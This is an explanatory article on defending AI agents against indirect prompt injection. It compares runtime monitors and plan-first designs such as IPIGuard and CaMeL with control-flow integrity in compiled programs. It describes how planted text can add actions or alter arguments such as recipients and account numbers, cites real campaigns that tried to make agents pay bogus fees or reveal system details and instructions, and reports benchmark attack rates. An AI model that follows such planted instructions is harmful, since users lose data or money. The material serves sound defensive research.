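# Runtime integrity checks for detecting when injected content takes over an AI agent

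## How does injected text take over an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool call (a request to run a named function with arguments, such as sending an email to a given address), reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared files, comes from people its user has never met. Anyone who can write in those places can plant text there, and the agent may act on it as though the user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's own message.

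Runtime integrity checks are programs that monitor an agent and try to catch such a takeover or stop it from doing damage. Many borrow from two older ideas in software security. Control-flow integrity restricts a running program to execution paths set in advance. Attestation gives another party signed evidence of what code a system is running or what state it is in. Engineers developed both for ordinary programs, whose steps are written in advance, but an agent works out its steps as it runs, partly from text that an attacker may have written.

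### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call. The result goes into the context, the running text the model reads before every choice, and the cycle starts again.

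Some tools only look things up, while others change something by writing files, sending emails or running commands. Most of the damage happens through the second kind, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls execution tools.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. On the first pass through the loop, the model calls a page-reading tool, which adds the page's text to the context. On the second pass, the model writes a summary and calls the email tool with two arguments, a recipient and a body. By then the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the page's author wrote. The page is allowed to determine the body of the email, because the body summarises it, but not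 the recipient, whom the user has already named.

At this point, the attacker has published a web page and the agent has read it because its user told it to, so nobody has broken into anything.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent keeps everything in a single context, with the parts separated by markers that are also text. Developers also add role labels and warnings not to obey retrieved documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all three measures as useful practice, but not a hard security boundary.

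*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database runs part of that input as a command. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection; better recognition of hostile input did not. The programmer fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the visitor's input afterwards as a value, so the database never parses it as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions.

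Could better training teach a model the difference anyway? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit on how far that can go. A language model turns every word into a vector, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. Suppose an ideal observer had to decide from the model's internal representation alone whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate would be

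P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the ideal observer would still get one case in a hundred wrong. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all.

Pant and colleagues' proof assumes that the overlap holds in the deeper layers, where each representation also reflects position and surrounding text. The overlap is certain only for single word vectors. Their security property is also narrower than resistance to injection. It requires a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory to stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was encoded, would satisfy this property. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee from inside the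 model, but it doesn't show how often a given model fails.

A low failure rate per attempt can still offer little protection if an attacker keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, under attack in coding environments: 4.7% of attacks succeeded within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" and moves on from.

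Pant and colleagues list the designs that their theorem does not cover. These include external policy engines, which are programs outside the model that allow or block tool calls. Most runtime checks are of this kind.

### What counts as a takeover

A takeover, in plain words, is the state in which untrusted content, and not the user's request, determines an action of the agent or an argument that gives the action its effect. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, a paper that proposes fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, give a more formal version. They write the user's task as a sequence of tool calls,

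T_u = {t¹(a¹), t²(a²), …, tⁿ(aⁿ)}

where each t is a tool and each a is the set of arguments it receives. An injection succeeds when the planted text changes T_u into a new sequence T_u′ that contains the attacker's own calls: T_adv ⊆ T_u′. Nothing in this formula requires the user's calls to disappear. The boss can receive a perfectly good summary while a second email goes somewhere else, so a finished task is no evidence that the agent stayed under its user's control.

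An attacker can add *a new action* to the agent's sequence of calls. After reading the page, the agent in the example might also forward the user's inbox to a stranger. This changes the order of steps, which programmers call control flow, by adding a call the task didn't need. A check that has a list of the expected calls can detect the extra one.

*A changed argument* is harder to see. An and colleagues give the case of a user who asks an agent to pay for an order while planted text asks for a transfer to another account. Both tasks need the same payment tool, so the agent makes the expected calls but sends the money to the wrong account. The email example has the same weakness, because the agent can read one page and send one email, as expected, but to the wrong recipient. The control flow is intact in these cases, and the fault is in the data flow, the route by which each value reached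 the call. Fan and colleagues locate the danger in "authority-bearing arguments", which decide where an action goes or what it does, such as recipients, web addresses, file paths and commands. The planted text need not look like an instruction. Kim and colleagues list a separate attack, malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies only a false value and waits for the agent to use it in a sensitive operation.

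In *altered text with no action*, the page slants the summary or makes the agent recommend a bad product, but every tool call and every authority-bearing argument stays as the user intended. Narisetty and colleagues would call this a content failure rather than an authorisation failure, and Fan and colleagues exclude it from what their monitor guarantees. It is not a takeover under the definition above, but it can still cause harm, since the user may act on a false summary. A check that looks only at actions cannot detect it.

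It is less clear what counts as a takeover when the user delegates the decision. One task in the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number presumably has to come from that file, which someone else wrote. An and colleagues concede that once a user has authorised an agent to act on outside content, planted instructions look like part of the user's goal. They advise users not to make such requests, which seems a lot to ask. Wang and colleagues point out that real agents constantly choose their next step based on what they find, for instance in configuration files, and that benchmarks without such tasks make defences look more useful than they are. Whether a payment is a takeover depends on how much the user meant to delegate, and a log of tool calls does not record that.

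### What the attacker controls

Most research on these defences shares one threat model, which Narisetty and colleagues set out in full. The attacker writes the content of at least one source that the agent reads, knows how the system and its defence work, and can improve the text and try again. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or tamper with the layer that checks the agent's actions. Kim and colleagues describe such an outsider as the most constrained adversary, and a highly realistic one.

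The developer's system prompt and the user's own message count as trusted. Everything else counts as untrusted, including tool results, stored memories and the output of other agents. The usual trust in the user's message looks fragile because users sometimes paste in text they did not write, which then carries the user's authority. The usual trust in tool descriptions also looks fragile. An and colleagues treat these descriptions as reliable when their agent plans, but Kim and colleagues count poisoned tool descriptions among the attacks open to an outsider. An agent that planned from a poisoned description would be following the attacker's instructions before it opened any web page.

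Attackers have begun to try this in public, with modest results so far. Google searched archived snapshots of the web and found mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and amateur experiments, although detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler, one of which tried to make coding agents pay for a bogus licence key. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested in a sandbox made the payment. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some money but no payment of the amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed victim. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case involving a legitimate company, whose command-line tool returned error messages in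 December telling agents to hand over details of the user's computer and the agents' own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. No public evidence shows that any agent complied.

### Detecting a takeover and preventing its effects

Some defences scan incoming text for planted instructions, but this is a rough signal. When Google searched the web for such instructions, most of the early hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, and the team needed a second filter by a language model and then human review to remove them. An agent can also read hostile text and carry on with its work, so finding that text doesn't show that the agent has been taken over. To detect a takeover, a check has to examine the agent's calls, their arguments or its internal activity and determine whether something other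 than the user's request is steering it.

Prevention can work without determining whether an attack caused an action. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. If the policy forbids web content from choosing an email recipient, the monitor blocks the call whether the page was hostile or the model made a mistake. Fan and colleagues state that their monitor "is not a detector for malicious strings".

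Detectors and monitors also fail in different ways. A detector may miss an attack, and an alarm raised after the agent has sent an email is useful only for investigation. A monitor with a badly written policy blocks legitimate work or permits harmful calls, and it may repeat the error every time. Even when the monitor blocks a call, the injected text stays in the agent's context, and the agent may still follow it by making a call that the policy allows.

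### AgentDojo and its measures

Researchers have tested many of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and made-up data. A user task is a request such as summarising a day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 attack cases.

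| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Debenedetti and colleagues plant the injected text in places that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls, which they use to put the text where the agent will look. Ordinary code then compares the environment before and after the run to check, for example, whether the email was sent or the money was transferred. They did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

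Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met. These measures need to be read together because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks. With 629 attack cases, a success rate of 1% means about six successful attacks.

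The 2024 AgentDojo scores are outdated, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of task pairings at over 900, so percentages from different papers may be based on different sets of cases. AgentDojo's scoring code mostly checks for changes in the environment, so it measures new actions and changed arguments much better than it measures false summaries.

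## What does control-flow integrity guarantee in ordinary software?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) relies on a control-flow graph, a map of a program's steps and the permitted transfers between them. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed CFI as a defence for programs in languages such as C and C++, where a bug can let the program write outside the memory it has reserved. *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) attributes two thirds of the security issues in large code bases to bugs of this kind. CFI tries to stop an attacker from using such a bug to choose what the program does next, but it doesn't remove the bug itself.

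### How an attacker redirects a program

A processor runs a program's instructions in order until one makes it jump elsewhere. A direct jump has a fixed destination written into the instruction. For an indirect jump, the processor looks up the destination while the program runs, which is necessary when the destination can vary. For example, a general sorting function has to call whatever comparison function its caller supplies, so the caller passes it that function's address, called a function pointer.

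Returns are indirect jumps too. When one function calls another, the processor saves the address of the instruction after the call so that it can resume there afterward. It saves this return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the functions' working data. If a program copies an incoming message onto the stack without checking its length, a long message can run past its allotted space and overwrite the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the address the attacker wrote. An attacker who can overwrite a function pointer can likewise choose where the next call that uses it goes.

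The simplest way to exploit control over a program's execution is to send the processor to code the attacker has just written into memory. Modern systems block that by refusing to execute memory that holds data. Attackers responded by reusing code the program already contains. Intel (2020), introducing its own countermeasure, describes one such technique, called return-oriented programming. The attacker plants a series of return addresses, each leading to a short run of existing instructions that ends in another return. Together these fragments perform a computation that no programmer wrote. Inspecting the code reveals nothing wrong, because every instruction belongs to the legitimate program and only the order in which they run is abnormal.

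### Labels and checks

Abadi and colleagues compute the graph before the program runs. Their tool analyses a compiled Windows program, without needing its source code, and works out which destinations each indirect jump may have. Direct jumps need no check at run time because the tool can verify them once. For indirect jumps, the tool rewrites the program, placing a label (a 32-bit number) at every permitted destination and a short check before every indirect jump. The check compares the label at the destination with the label assigned to that jump, and stops the program if they differ.

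The paper's example is a function called sort2, which sorts two lists by calling a function called sort twice. On the first call it passes sort the address of lt, which tests whether one number is less than another. On the second it passes the address of gt, which tests whether one number is greater. These are the transfers between the four functions:

| Transfer | Kind | Label checked | Permitted destinations |
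|---|---|---|---|
| sort2 calls sort | Direct | None | Start of sort |
| sort calls the comparison function | Indirect | 17 | Start of lt or start of gt |
| lt or gt returns | Indirect | 23 | The point in sort just after the comparison |
| sort returns | Indirect | 55 | The point in sort2 after the first call or after the second |

If an attacker replaces the pointer to lt with the address of a function that runs system commands, the check doesn't find label 17 there and stops the program. But if the attacker replaces lt with gt, the check finds label 17 and allows the call. The list comes out in the wrong order and CFI doesn't detect the change, because the graph allows calls to both functions.

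Returns have a similar gap. Both return points in sort2 carry label 55, so an attacker could make the first call to sort return to the point after the second call, skipping the second sort.

### The shadow stack

The labels can't close that gap because the graph records which returns are possible, not which call is in progress. Abadi and colleagues therefore add a shadow stack, a second record of return addresses in memory that the rest of the program cannot write to. Each call saves its return address on both stacks, and each return takes its destination from the protected copy. When the first call to sort finishes, the program can return only to the point just after that call.

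The shadow stack must be protected, because an attacker who can overwrite the ordinary stack could also overwrite an unprotected copy. The 2005 version keeps the shadow stack in a separate memory segment, and CFI itself guarantees that only the code it inserts can reach that segment.

### What the theorem covers

The attacker in this model is very strong. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. In return, they need three assumptions about the rest of the machine:

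- The label numbers appear nowhere else in the program's code. Otherwise a jump to an accidental match would pass the check.
- The program cannot modify its own code while running. Otherwise an attacker could overwrite the checks.
- The processor will not execute data. Otherwise an attacker could write new code into data memory with the right label in front of it.

The checks also use a few registers, small storage slots inside the processor, which the attacker must not be able to change. Otherwise, the attacker could alter a destination after the check had approved it.

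Abadi and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simplified machine. They describe its state by the code memory M_c, the data memory M_d, the registers R and the program counter pc, which holds the address of the next instruction. Leaving aside the registers that the attacker may also change, an attack step looks like this:

(M_c | M_d, R, pc) →ₐ (M_c | M_d′, R, pc)

An attack step can change the data memory to any new contents M_d′, but it leaves the code and the program counter unchanged. The theorem covers any run S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ that starts at the first instruction of a program with the checks properly in place. Every step in such a run is either an attack step or a normal step to an instruction that the control-flow graph allows. The proof is by induction on the length of the run.

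This guarantee holds for every possible value of M_d′, including inputs that no defender has seen before, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. That is a large part of CFI's appeal. But it covers only the path execution takes through the code, not what the program computes with the attacker's data along the way. The simplified machine also leaves out features of real systems such as threads and dynamic linking, and Abadi and colleagues did not repeat the proof for x86 processors. They did add a separate verifier that inspects the rewritten program before it runs, so users need not trust the more complicated rewriting tool.

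In a 2005 prototype with few optimisations, running on a Pentium 4, the checks increased the running time of standard benchmark programs by 16% on average. The increase for individual programs ranged from 0% to 45%. With the shadow stack, the average increase was 21%.

Abadi and colleagues also ran 18 buffer overflow tests, and CFI stopped every attack. They then examined well-known exploits by hand and concluded that CFI would have blocked the ones used by the Blaster and Slammer worms, but not the one used by Nimda. Nimda got software to launch a command shell by exploiting a mistake in how that software parsed text such as web addresses. CFI would not have caught this because the program was following a path in its own control-flow graph, although with an input that should never have reached it.

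### Coarse and fine graphs

The theorem holds for any graph the defender supplies, even a bad one. Becker and colleagues point out that no algorithm can work out exactly where every pointer can lead in all programs. Toolmakers have to estimate, and they err on the side of including too many paths because a missing one would stop the program during legitimate use. *SoK*, another survey of the field (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), accordingly defines CFI in terms of an "over-approximated" graph, one with more paths than the program needs. The 2005 tool let an indirect call reach any function whose address the program ever used as a value.

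A coarse scheme sorts destinations into a few broad classes that are the same for every program. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard has a single class, so an indirect call may go to any function on an approved list. A fine-grained scheme makes more distinctions. The LLVM compiler's version of CFI groups functions by type, so a pointer to a function that takes two integers can't be used to call one that takes text.

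Abadi and colleagues thought that even one or two labels for a whole program would give "significant guarantees". *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar coarse policy on a tiny program with a deliberate flaw. The policy cut the number of permitted destinations by about 99%, from 1,850,580 to 19,611, but an attacker could still run any code using only five fragments from the remaining destinations. The share of destinations that a scheme removes is therefore a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only a few useful ones and 1% of a large program contains plenty.

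### Bending control flow inside the graph

Even the most precise control-flow graph would allow some attacks. Carlini and colleagues considered the best graph that any analysis could produce, which contains a transfer if, and only if, some harmless run of the program makes that transfer. Removing anything more would break the program. Nobody knows how to build such a graph for real software, so they confirmed by hand that every transfer in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

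Even this graph leaves openings, because control-flow integrity checks each transfer separately. Suppose functions A and C both call function B. The graph must allow B to return to either one, so when A calls B, an attacker can make B return to C. The graph allows both transfers, but the program would never make them in that sequence on its own. Carlini and colleagues call this control-flow bending, as opposed to hijacking. Widely used functions, such as the memory allocator, have so many callers that an attacker can make them return to almost any part of the program.

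The researchers studied six programs: the web servers nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyser Wireshark, the PDF reader Xpdf and the MySQL database client. They assumed an attacker who could write to memory freely, but only at one moment. They report that powerful attacks remained possible in every program except Apache, where CFI made the particular bug useless. For two of the five vulnerable programs, Xpdf and MySQL, they could not reproduce the published exploit and assumed that the attacker had gained control of memory.

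If that assumption holds for all six programs, an attacker could run arbitrary code in each of them when there was no shadow stack. Adding a shadow stack prevented this in three of them (nginx, Xpdf and MySQL). Carlini and colleagues conclude that CFI is not secure without protected returns and offers only partial protection with them.

How much protection CFI provides depends heavily on the program. In nginx, a master process launches other programs, while separate worker processes handle requests from the internet. No path in the control-flow graph leads from a worker's request-handling code to the code that launches programs, so an attacker who corrupts a worker can't reach that code once a shadow stack is in place. The smbclient program is an interpreter that carries out its user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can make it issue any command the user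 could have typed. These commands all follow normal paths through the graph, and Carlini and colleagues judge that CFI adds essentially nothing here. An AI agent with a broad set of tools looks much more like smbclient than nginx.

### Attacks that change only data

An attacker may not need to change the program's control flow. In a data-only attack, the program executes a sequence of instructions that could also occur in an innocent run, but with a corrupted value. For example, when a Wireshark user saves a file, an attacker who controls memory can change the file's name and so overwrite a different file. Neither a perfect control-flow graph nor a shadow stack helps against this, since every call and return is correct.

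In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) showed that non-control-data attacks worked against real file-transfer, remote-login and web servers. Writing in the same year as the original CFI paper, they predicted that attackers would turn to corrupting data once defences closed off control flow. Chong (2025) wrote in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that these attacks can do as much damage as hijacking control flow and that defenders have still not dealt with them adequately.

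The agent's misdirected payment in the previous section is the same problem. In *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, Castro, Costa and Harris (2006) proposed a counterpart to CFI for ordinary programs. Their scheme computes an approximate data-flow graph of the program in advance and protects the values as well as the order of steps.

### From research to processors

Chip makers have since built parts of CFI into hardware. Intel introduced its version, Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), with its Tiger Lake processors. On every call, the processor saves the return address to both the ordinary stack and a shadow stack that applications cannot directly modify. On every return, it compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ. A companion feature, indirect branch tracking, requires indirect calls and jumps to land on a marker instruction. The markers are all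 alike, so this check is coarse. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, 64-bit Linux supports the shadow stack only for applications and branch tracking only for the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Arm processors have a similar scheme with three kinds of marker. They also offer pointer authentication, which puts a short cryptographic code in the unused bits of an address and verifies it before use. Software can use this to tie a return address to the current stack position. Becker and colleagues rate this as weaker than a hardware shadow stack, because stack positions recur during a run and an attacker may be able to swap in another validly signed address.

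CFI is available but not used everywhere. Becker and colleagues analysed 33 Android system images in 2024 and found that, depending on the variant, up to 94% of programs and 93% of shared libraries lacked it. Every program they examined relied on at least one unprotected library. Android's version of CFI allows any indirect call into such a library, so a single one can undo the protection of everything that loads it. On Windows, only 2.63% of files were unprotected, although the standard releases used coarse-grained CFI. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* (2025) still describes adoption as inconsistent.

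All of these schemes act immediately, on the machine running the program, and leave no evidence for a remote party. A related technique, control-flow attestation, produces that evidence.

### What an agent would need

To work on an agent as it does on a program, CFI needs a control-flow graph fixed before the attack begins, a checker the attacker cannot alter, and a clear separation between control and data. Of these, only the checker is easy to provide for an agent.

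CFI's checks sit in code that the attacker cannot write to, and they work correctly even if the attacker controls all of data memory. Ordinary software runs an agent's tool calls, so a reference monitor in that software can provide a comparable check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, puts the check there and assumes the attacker cannot alter that software.

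The check must also cover every route to an action. Santos-Grueiro warns that a tool the check doesn't cover breaks the guarantee, much as an unprotected library does on Android.

The control-flow graph is harder to obtain for an agent than for an ordinary program, whose steps are all written before the analysis begins and before the attacker's input arrives. CFI can protect the program that runs the agent's loop, but this achieves very little because the loop's graph allows any tool to follow any other, as in a coarse CFI scheme with a single label. The model chooses each step at run time, so the code does not contain the order of steps that matters to the user. A graph drawn from those choices would come too late, because the attacker could already have influenced them. Some agent systems try to avoid this problem by fixing a plan before they read anything untrusted.

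An agent's context also lacks a clear line between control and data, as the previous section explained. In a compiled program, return addresses and function pointers determine where execution goes, and a tool can find every instruction that uses them. Code and data occupy separate memory, and the processor enforces the separation. For agents, Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a log from an automated software build. A coding agent may properly use the log to learn which file failed, but the log should not lead it to run a command on the company's live database.

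Tool calls restore some of the structure, because a checker can inspect each argument separately. However, Santos-Grueiro found that, in 192 test cases, requiring calls to have the correct format stopped none of the unauthorised ones. A format check can confirm that a recipient is an email address, but it can't determine who chose that address.

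## Can an agent be held to steps fixed before it reads untrusted content?

An agent can have something like a control-flow graph if the model writes down its steps after reading the user's request but before reading any web pages, emails or files. Ordinary software then carries out those steps, and nothing the agent reads later can add to them. Researchers call this design plan-first or plan-then-execute, and Wang and colleagues describe separating planning from execution as a common pattern.

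In the email example, the plan contains two tool calls, one to read the page and one to email a summary of it to the boss. If the page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the software never does so, however persuasive the text is, because the plan has no step for it. Like CFI in ordinary programs, this defence works without anyone having to recognise the attack.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that sets which tools run and in what order for any results the tools may return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within such a plan and the plan was based only on trusted information, such as the user's instruction. The plan may contain branches, for example to book a hotel only if it costs less than a set amount. Untrusted content can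 then determine which branch the agent takes, but it can't create a new one.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns for restricting an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some tasks in return for security.

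| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results, because the model doesn't read them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls, then fills in details as it reads | The arguments of the planned calls |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
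| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text and stores its answers where the planning model can use but not read them | The stored answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which can call tools and models without tools | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message from the context before the model writes its reply | Whatever remains in the context |

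Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe plan-then-execute as a form of control-flow integrity. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the body of the email.

A plan also protects less when the tools it allows are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant whose plan allows it only to search for files and move them. Injected text could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The smbclient program had the same weakness under CFI.

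### IPIGuard's graph of tool calls

IPIGuard, proposed by An and colleagues, is an elaborate version of plan-then-execute. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model builds a tool dependency graph from the user's request, the tool descriptions and trusted background such as the user's profile. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, and an arrow between two nodes means that one call depends on the other's result. The graph has no loops, so the agent can always make each call after the ones it depends on.

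At this early stage the model often can't know what an argument should be. In one of An and colleagues' cases, a user wants a calendar reminder about booking a hotel in Tokyo, with the hotel's address as the location. The plan includes a call to look up the address and a call to create the reminder, with the location marked as unknown text. After the lookup, the model fills in the address. It is prompted to change only the arguments marked unknown.

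A rigid plan would also fail whenever the agent discovers that it has to look further. Another user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The plan provides for reading one channel, but there are four. An and colleagues therefore sort the tools into query tools, which retrieve information, and command tools, which change something. IPIGuard lets the agent add calls to query tools during the run but filters out any new call to a command tool.

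An agent can leak data by reading a web page, because requesting the page also sends a message to whoever runs the site. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent that looks up a user's account number and then reads a hostile email. The email gets the agent to request a web address that contains the account number, which reveals it to the attacker. An and colleagues argue that extra reading is safe even if planted text prompted it. AgentDojo counts some visits to an attacker's website as successful attacks, but An and colleagues dismiss these as having no real-world impact. Dongol's example suggests that the impact depends on what the agent puts in the address.

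IPIGuard's last component handles cases where the user's task and the attacker's task use the same tool. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Spotify the difference after a price rise. The plan has a call to read recent transactions and a call to send money, whose recipient and amount are still unknown. If someone has planted a payment request in the transaction history, the agent could fill in the attacker's account number without departing from the plan.

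To prevent this, An and colleagues tell the model to treat any instruction it finds in tool results as a separate new call. IPIGuard adds a fake result to the context reporting that the extra task is complete, without executing the call. The model goes back to filling in the arguments for the user's payment, and in the Spotify case the agent sends the correct 5.00 to the correct account.

### What IPIGuard's parts contribute

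An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and four published styles of attack. IPIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 13.16% to 0.69% and raised average utility under attack from 54.30% to 58.77%. Without an attack, utility was 68.04% for the undefended agent and 67.01% with IPIGuard, a difference of one task in 97. Elsewhere the paper reports 69.07% for the full system, one task above the undefended agent, so the two can fairly be called equal.

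An and colleagues report that their method uses about twice as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Under the most successful of the four attacks, input rose from 6,165 to 14,605 tokens per task and output from 179 to 560. The average task took 14 seconds instead of 7.

They also switched parts of the system off to see what each one did, again using the most successful attack:

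| Version | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.04% | 49.92% | 27.19% |
| Fixed plan only | 52.58% | 42.13% | 3.18% |
| Plan and added read-only calls | 64.95% | 52.46% | 4.77% |
| Plan and simulated calls | 51.55% | 49.76% | 0.32% |
| Full system | 69.07% | 57.07% | 0.64% |

The fixed plan alone cut successful attacks from 171 to 20 out of 629, but the agent completed 15 fewer of the 97 user tasks. Allowing extra read-only calls recovered most of those tasks but let ten more attacks succeed. The simulated calls stopped nearly all the remaining attacks.

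A simpler defence in the same test only restricted the agent to tools chosen based on the user's request. The attack succeeded against it in 4.93% of cases, a rate not much higher than for the fixed plan. This restriction works like a coarse control-flow graph, limiting which tools can run but not their order. Most of AgentDojo's attacks seem to need a tool that the user's task doesn't, and even a coarse restriction stops those.

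The simulated calls give weaker protection than the plan because software can enforce the plan whatever the model does, while a simulated call helps only if the model separates the planted instruction from the user's task. An and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to rare failures at this step. A simulated call also doesn't help when an attacker plants a false account number without an instruction, because there is no instruction to divert.

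Results also varied with the model. When GPT-4o both planned and executed the tasks, 1.75% of attacks succeeded. Using a better model only for planning improved utility at little extra cost, since planning accounts for about a fifth of the tokens. With the reasoning model o4-mini as planner and GPT-4o-mini as executor, utility under attack rose from 57.07% to 64.39%, attack success rose from 0.64% to 1.11%, and the cost of the whole test rose from $6.73 to $7.99.

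### CaMeL's two models and interpreter

Unlike IPIGuard, the Dual LLM pattern doesn't let a model that has read untrusted text propose tool calls. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the pattern in 2023, and Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL. Willison presents CaMeL as an answer to the basic problem of trusted and untrusted text sharing one stream.

CaMeL has a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program. For the email example, the program could look like this:

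```
page = read_page("example.com/report")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
send_email("boss@company.com", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the page, stores the text as "page", passes that text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as "summary", and sends the email. The privileged model never sees the page or the summary. Even if planted text takes over the quarantined model completely, the worst result is a bad summary, because that model can only return a value. The boss's address is a constant in the program, so its safety doesn't depend on a model following an instruction not to change it.

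CaMeL also attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record its origin and who may receive it, according to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026). Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' capabilities against a policy for that tool. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it, or require a recipient's address to come from a trusted source. Someone has to write these policies for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the guarantee depends on their being correct and complete.

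In CaMeL, the program determines which calls can happen, and the capabilities separately restrict the values those calls can use. A developer can use CaMeL without any policies, but then only the first protection, on control flow, remains.

### CaMeL's results

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises results on AgentDojo in which CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tests by other teams support the security claim but show a considerable loss of utility.

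*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 29 user tasks (29.9%), while the competing system completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 31.0% of cases. The team had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

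Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowers task success less when the model is stronger. They tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

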